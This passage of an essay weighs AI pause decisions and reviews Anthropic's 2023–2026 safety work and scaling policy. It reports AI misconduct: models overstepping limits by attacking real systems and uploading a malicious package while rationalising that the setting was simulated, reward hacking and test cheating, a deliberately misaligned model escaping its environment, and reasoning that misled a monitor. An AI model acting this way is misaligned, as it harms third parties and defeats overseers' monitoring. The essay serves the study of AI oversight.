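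The curse has conflicting implications for a developer. She has reason to hold back because she should distrust her own optimism, but a more optimistic rival may go ahead anyway, which makes her restraint less valuable. Suppose a halt requires all five developers to stop, and the other four decide independently. If each of them holds back with probability 84%, all four do so 50% of the time, so the fifth developer's restraint raises the chance of a halt by 50 points. That is above the earlier threshold of 36, so she should hold back. If each holds back with probability 70%, all four do so only 24% of the time, and she should go ahead. Holding back becomes the better choice when that probability reaches about 78%.

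Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. Five developers can keep a halt going if they trust one another, but with the same beliefs about alignment, they will all go ahead if each expects the others to. A verified agreement would help by changing these expectations. Private restraint may achieve little, since rivals who don't know about it have no reason to respond.

### The costs of delay

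Delay also does irreversible harm. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that an aligned superintelligence might save many of them. That is about 62 million deaths a year in a world of roughly 8 billion. On the generous assumption that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die during the delay.

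Bostrom rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation, and whether to wait for a better surgeon. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

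(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

These numbers compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that the best plan is often to move quickly until a system is ready, then pause for some months or a few years before launching it. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system is ready, because researchers can then study the real system, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In some cases, he finds it best to speed up the earlier stage to reach this period sooner. This argument is close to Anthropic's case for working with the most capable models, but it requires a developer who is able and willing to stop when the system is ready. The repeated-risk problem also returns if systems become dangerous before anyone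 recognises that they are ready to launch.

Everything in this analysis depends on whose survival counts. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves out the value of future generations. The difference shows up in a simple timing rule, which he attributes to a 2021 model by Binder. People should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement no longer exceeds the background risk of waiting. If the risk of launching falls at a steady proportional rate k, and waiting carries a constant background risk μ per year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

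μ / (μ + k)

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so k is about 0.105. Bostrom assumes that existing people have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. (Today's death rate is only about 0.8%, because most deaths come late in life.) Someone who cares about existing people would then do best to launch after five months, when the risk is about 19%. Someone who cares about the survival of humanity and puts other extinction risks at 0.1% a year would do best to wait 29 years, until the risk is about 0.9%.

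Economists reach similarly divided results. According to Bostrom, in a 2024 model by Charles Jones, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The choice depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value for people who are already well off. If AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the planner accepts much more total risk. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a seemingly almost negligible long-run extinction risk, particularly if she discounts the future little and expects AI to bring fast growth. Faster growth makes her more cautious because it gives humanity more to lose.

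*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher ones. It also concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a cautious developer would wait until the risk fell to 2%, while a selfish one would launch at 15%. A new technique that cuts the risk from 20% to 15% would lead the selfish developer to launch at once. Without it, the cautious developer might have launched first, at 2%.

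A halt can also go wrong in ways that a calculation of lives lost to delay leaves out, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen of them. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the halt, so that AI advances explosively once the halt ends. Halting too early could leave people less willing to stop later, when stopping would do more good. A temporary halt could also become permanent. He also says that a failed campaign for a pause might still bring more money for safety work.

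These possibilities raise the earlier threshold for restraint, which was based on a general halt reliably increasing survival in the hard scenario from 5% to 60%. If one halt in three backfired and left survival at 5%, a halt would add about 37 percentage points on average. A developer's restraint would then have to raise the chance of a halt by about 55 points, instead of 36, to be better than going ahead. Work that makes a halt less likely to backfire, such as reliable ways to detect secret training, would lower the threshold.

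## Check a real allocation: Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, Anthropic has had to decide how to divide its safety research and when to hold back from training or testing more capable models. Outsiders can compare these decisions with the company's 2023 plan, but only roughly for research, because the plan gives no figures for staff or spending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. That fraction could be a tenth or a half, and it covers misuse and economic disruption as well as alignment. Outsiders can therefore sort Anthropic's projects by the scenario they would help in, but can't tell how much effort each scenario gets.

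One figure exists, for a temporary move. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April 2026. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. Anthropic said it did this because its new Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because its own use of autonomous agents had outgrown its monitoring. The company can clearly shift people quickly, as it promised in 2023. But it wasn't responding to new evidence about how hard alignment is, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

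### Fixing failures that people can measure

Several of Anthropic's 2026 projects use AI agents to fix known faults in other models. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces faults such as political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) with very little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the idea to ten failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task).

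For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method in writing. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on test questions.

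A method's score on a test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 40% to 85%, for example, closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on even one test scored zero for that failure. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

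The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures, according to Anthropic's summary. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents never saw, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of about 150 attempts.

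Anthropic also claims in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, which is too strong. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods passed because the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but none of those attempts became a reported method.

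In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best set of roughly 2,400 training examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because it chose its data using scores from the same kind of automated audit that produced the final result. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long training on other tasks.

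These results mostly bear on the easy scenario and the easier end of the middle one, where people know what the failures are and can measure them. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no test to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-judge tasks will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Training would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and agents built from the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

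An earlier project addressed a harder problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to do this and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as work towards aligning models smarter than people, which would matter most at the harder end of the middle scenario.

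Automation could also change how people should divide their own time. Wen and colleagues write that there are far more promising research directions than researchers to follow them. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. In the earlier invented example with 10 units of effort, suppose automation made work on the easy scenario ten times as productive. The best share for the easy scenario would fall from 0.7 units to 0.5, and nearly all of the freed effort would go to the hard scenario. So if real progress on easy problems takes less effort, that is a reason to move people away from them.

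### What audits and interpretability found

Anthropic's audits and interpretability research are supposed to find out which scenario is true, and both had an unplanned test in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a partner's configuration error had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

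Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

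The audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The automated researchers could not have worked on this unmeasured failure until somebody had discovered it and written a test for it.

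Monitoring had mixed results too. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was involved. A shared blind spot like this, where the same argument misleads both a model and its monitor, would undermine the "bumpers" proposal.

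Interpretability, the "big, risky bet" of 2023, made a small contribution. It "weakly suggested" that some of what Mythos 5 wrote was inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified. This evidence is somewhat useful because it doesn't depend on what the model says. But weak evidence about a model that was already misbehaving openly is far from showing that interpretability can distinguish a safe model from one that only appears safe.

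The incidents are some evidence against the easy scenario. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the three scenarios start out equally likely, and incidents like these had a 10% chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 50% chance in each of the other two. The probability of the easy scenario would fall to about 9%, and the middle and hard ones would each rise to about 45%. The incidents do little to distinguish those two, because Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they did and no goal beyond the assigned task. The lower rates in newer models suggest that training can reduce this fault. That would be expected in the middle scenario, but also in a hard one that looks manageable for now.

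### Whether the balance has moved

In 2023 Olah expected more projects aimed at pessimistic scenarios, such as deliberately supervising a model less closely to see whether misalignment develops. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it trained an Opus-class model on 80 tasks in which earlier models had been able to cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on several released models, and none misbehaved as badly.

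This experiment also came close to a limit Anthropic had set itself. In 2023 the company wrote that it would train dangerous tendencies into small models and didn't plan to do so with models capable of serious harm. It is debatable whether an Opus-class model is capable of serious harm. In the tests, another AI model simulated the effects of all the Opus-class model's actions, which reduced the danger.

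Sorted by where it would help most, the published work looks like this:

| Work | Scenario | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Automated fixes for known failures | Easy, and the easier end of the middle | Makes models safer where people can measure the fault |
| Training strong models under weak supervision | Harder end of the middle | Keeps training reliable when people can't check the answers |
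| Audits and monitoring | Middle and hard | Catches misaligned models, or provides evidence for a warning |
| Interpretability | Harder end of the middle, and hard | Might distinguish safe models from deceptive ones |
| Deliberately misaligned models | Middle and hard | Shows how misalignment arises and whether audits notice it |
| Security and containment | All three | Limits what a model, or a thief who steals it, can do |

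Anthropic has therefore done some work that could help in the hard scenario, including some of the kind Olah described. It is impossible to tell whether the share of such work has grown without staff or spending figures. The mix of projects fits concentration on the middle scenario much better than proportional allocation. If the scenarios were roughly equally likely, proportional allocation would call for substantial work on how to stop development. Most of the projects in the table help in the hard scenario only if they produce convincing evidence and other people act on it.

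### New terms for pausing

In 2023 Anthropic also said it would soon promise to develop models above certain levels of ability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that promise later that year in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This precautionary limit on a shared action applied regardless of what competitors did.

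Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with commitments that depend on competitors. The strictest of them concern a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
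| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that their risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay when Anthropic is in a close race with a competitor whose protections are weak. If alignment is hard, such a race may be the most dangerous situation. An April revision clarified that Anthropic is still free to pause whenever it sees fit, but rivals and governments can't rely on that as they could on a promise to pause.

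The company's main argument is that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

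The argument about competitors is sound if one developer's restraint rarely changes what the others do. In the earlier hypothetical example, restraint was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a general halt by more than 36 percentage points. But a published policy also affects what rivals expect. If every company promised to match the others' safety and waited for strong evidence that the others had moved first, none would ever have to stop. The new policy is still a precautionary limit, but it applies only when competition allows restraint.

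Version 3.0 treats shared actions as separate decisions, which the 2023 portfolio did not. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The reports are organised by type of threat, such as sabotage or biological weapons. Anthropic does not have to estimate separately the effects of training the next model if alignment turned out to be unsolvable.

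Anthropic had taken one precaution shortly before the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of research ability at which its policy required a case about the risks of misaligned goals. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. That is close to the 2023 rule of assuming the worst scenario may hold, although a report is much less burdensome than a delay.

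### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic did stop parts of its work several times that year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it uses to train models, for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those environments only after the problems were fixed.

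The July incidents led to wider pauses. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. By 31 August it had resumed the cybersecurity tests and most of the training, but some high-risk environments remained off until somebody could review them. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI, which had stopped some training for two weeks.

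These decisions are precautionary limits, and they make the company's claim about unilateral restraint look too general. In February, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow development alone, but the company could evidently pause selected work for a few weeks. That pause was also reversible and had a clear condition for restarting, whereas the halt discussed for the hard scenario might never have one.

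However, each pause followed a visible problem. Pausing in response to problems works in the middle scenario, where developers can find faults and repair them. In a hard scenario where models behave well until they are very powerful, no incident would trigger the pause in time. A limit meant for that scenario would have to stop training when the evidence of safety is weak, even if nothing has gone wrong.

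### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His two reasons, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

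He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models. They have no power to stop a training run in the published description.

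Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, though he did not propose to halt training. This argument mainly concerns the middle scenario, which accounted for most of the benefit of extra time in the earlier hypothetical comparison of Plans A and D.

He also called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. That supports the LessWrong reader's 2023 objection that people could learn a great deal from existing models before training larger ones. If so much is left to learn from today's models, the need for evidence is a weaker reason to train the next one.

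Critics disagree about the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race invites the worst outcomes but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists a range of readings. Some see a marketing ploy, while others see a plan that is "nowhere near enough" because people need to stop the technology entirely. The company in the lead does gain if everyone slows down, which doesn't make its argument wrong but is a good reason to want the checks done by people it can't dismiss.

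### What remains for the hard scenario

If research fails, Anthropic's 2023 plan depends on warning others and on their listening. The company's experience with biological risks is discouraging. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But Anthropic found that these tests couldn't prove the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. This uncertainty weakened its case when it asked others to act. Evidence that alignment is unsolvable would probably be harder to obtain and easier to dispute than evidence of biological risk.

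One threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects to keep showing that its models won't do this, but doesn't guarantee it, because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. For models that can largely automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence. This caution suits a hard scenario, but it is one of the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

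The September 2026 warning was much more prominent than anything Anthropic had tried before, and it won support from other companies faster than from governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". If governments refuse to act on a warning, the chance of survival in the hard scenario depends mostly on what developers are willing to give up.

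In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI laws and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster is not fixed, as it would be in a roll of dice, but depends on what developers and governments choose to do. One of those choices is whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A legal requirement would help more in the hard scenario than a voluntary commitment, because it would also bind the rivals whose progress Anthropic gives as its reason for not promising to stop. Embedded evaluators would help too, even if no alignment method ever works, because they could confirm to other companies and governments that a developer had stopped.
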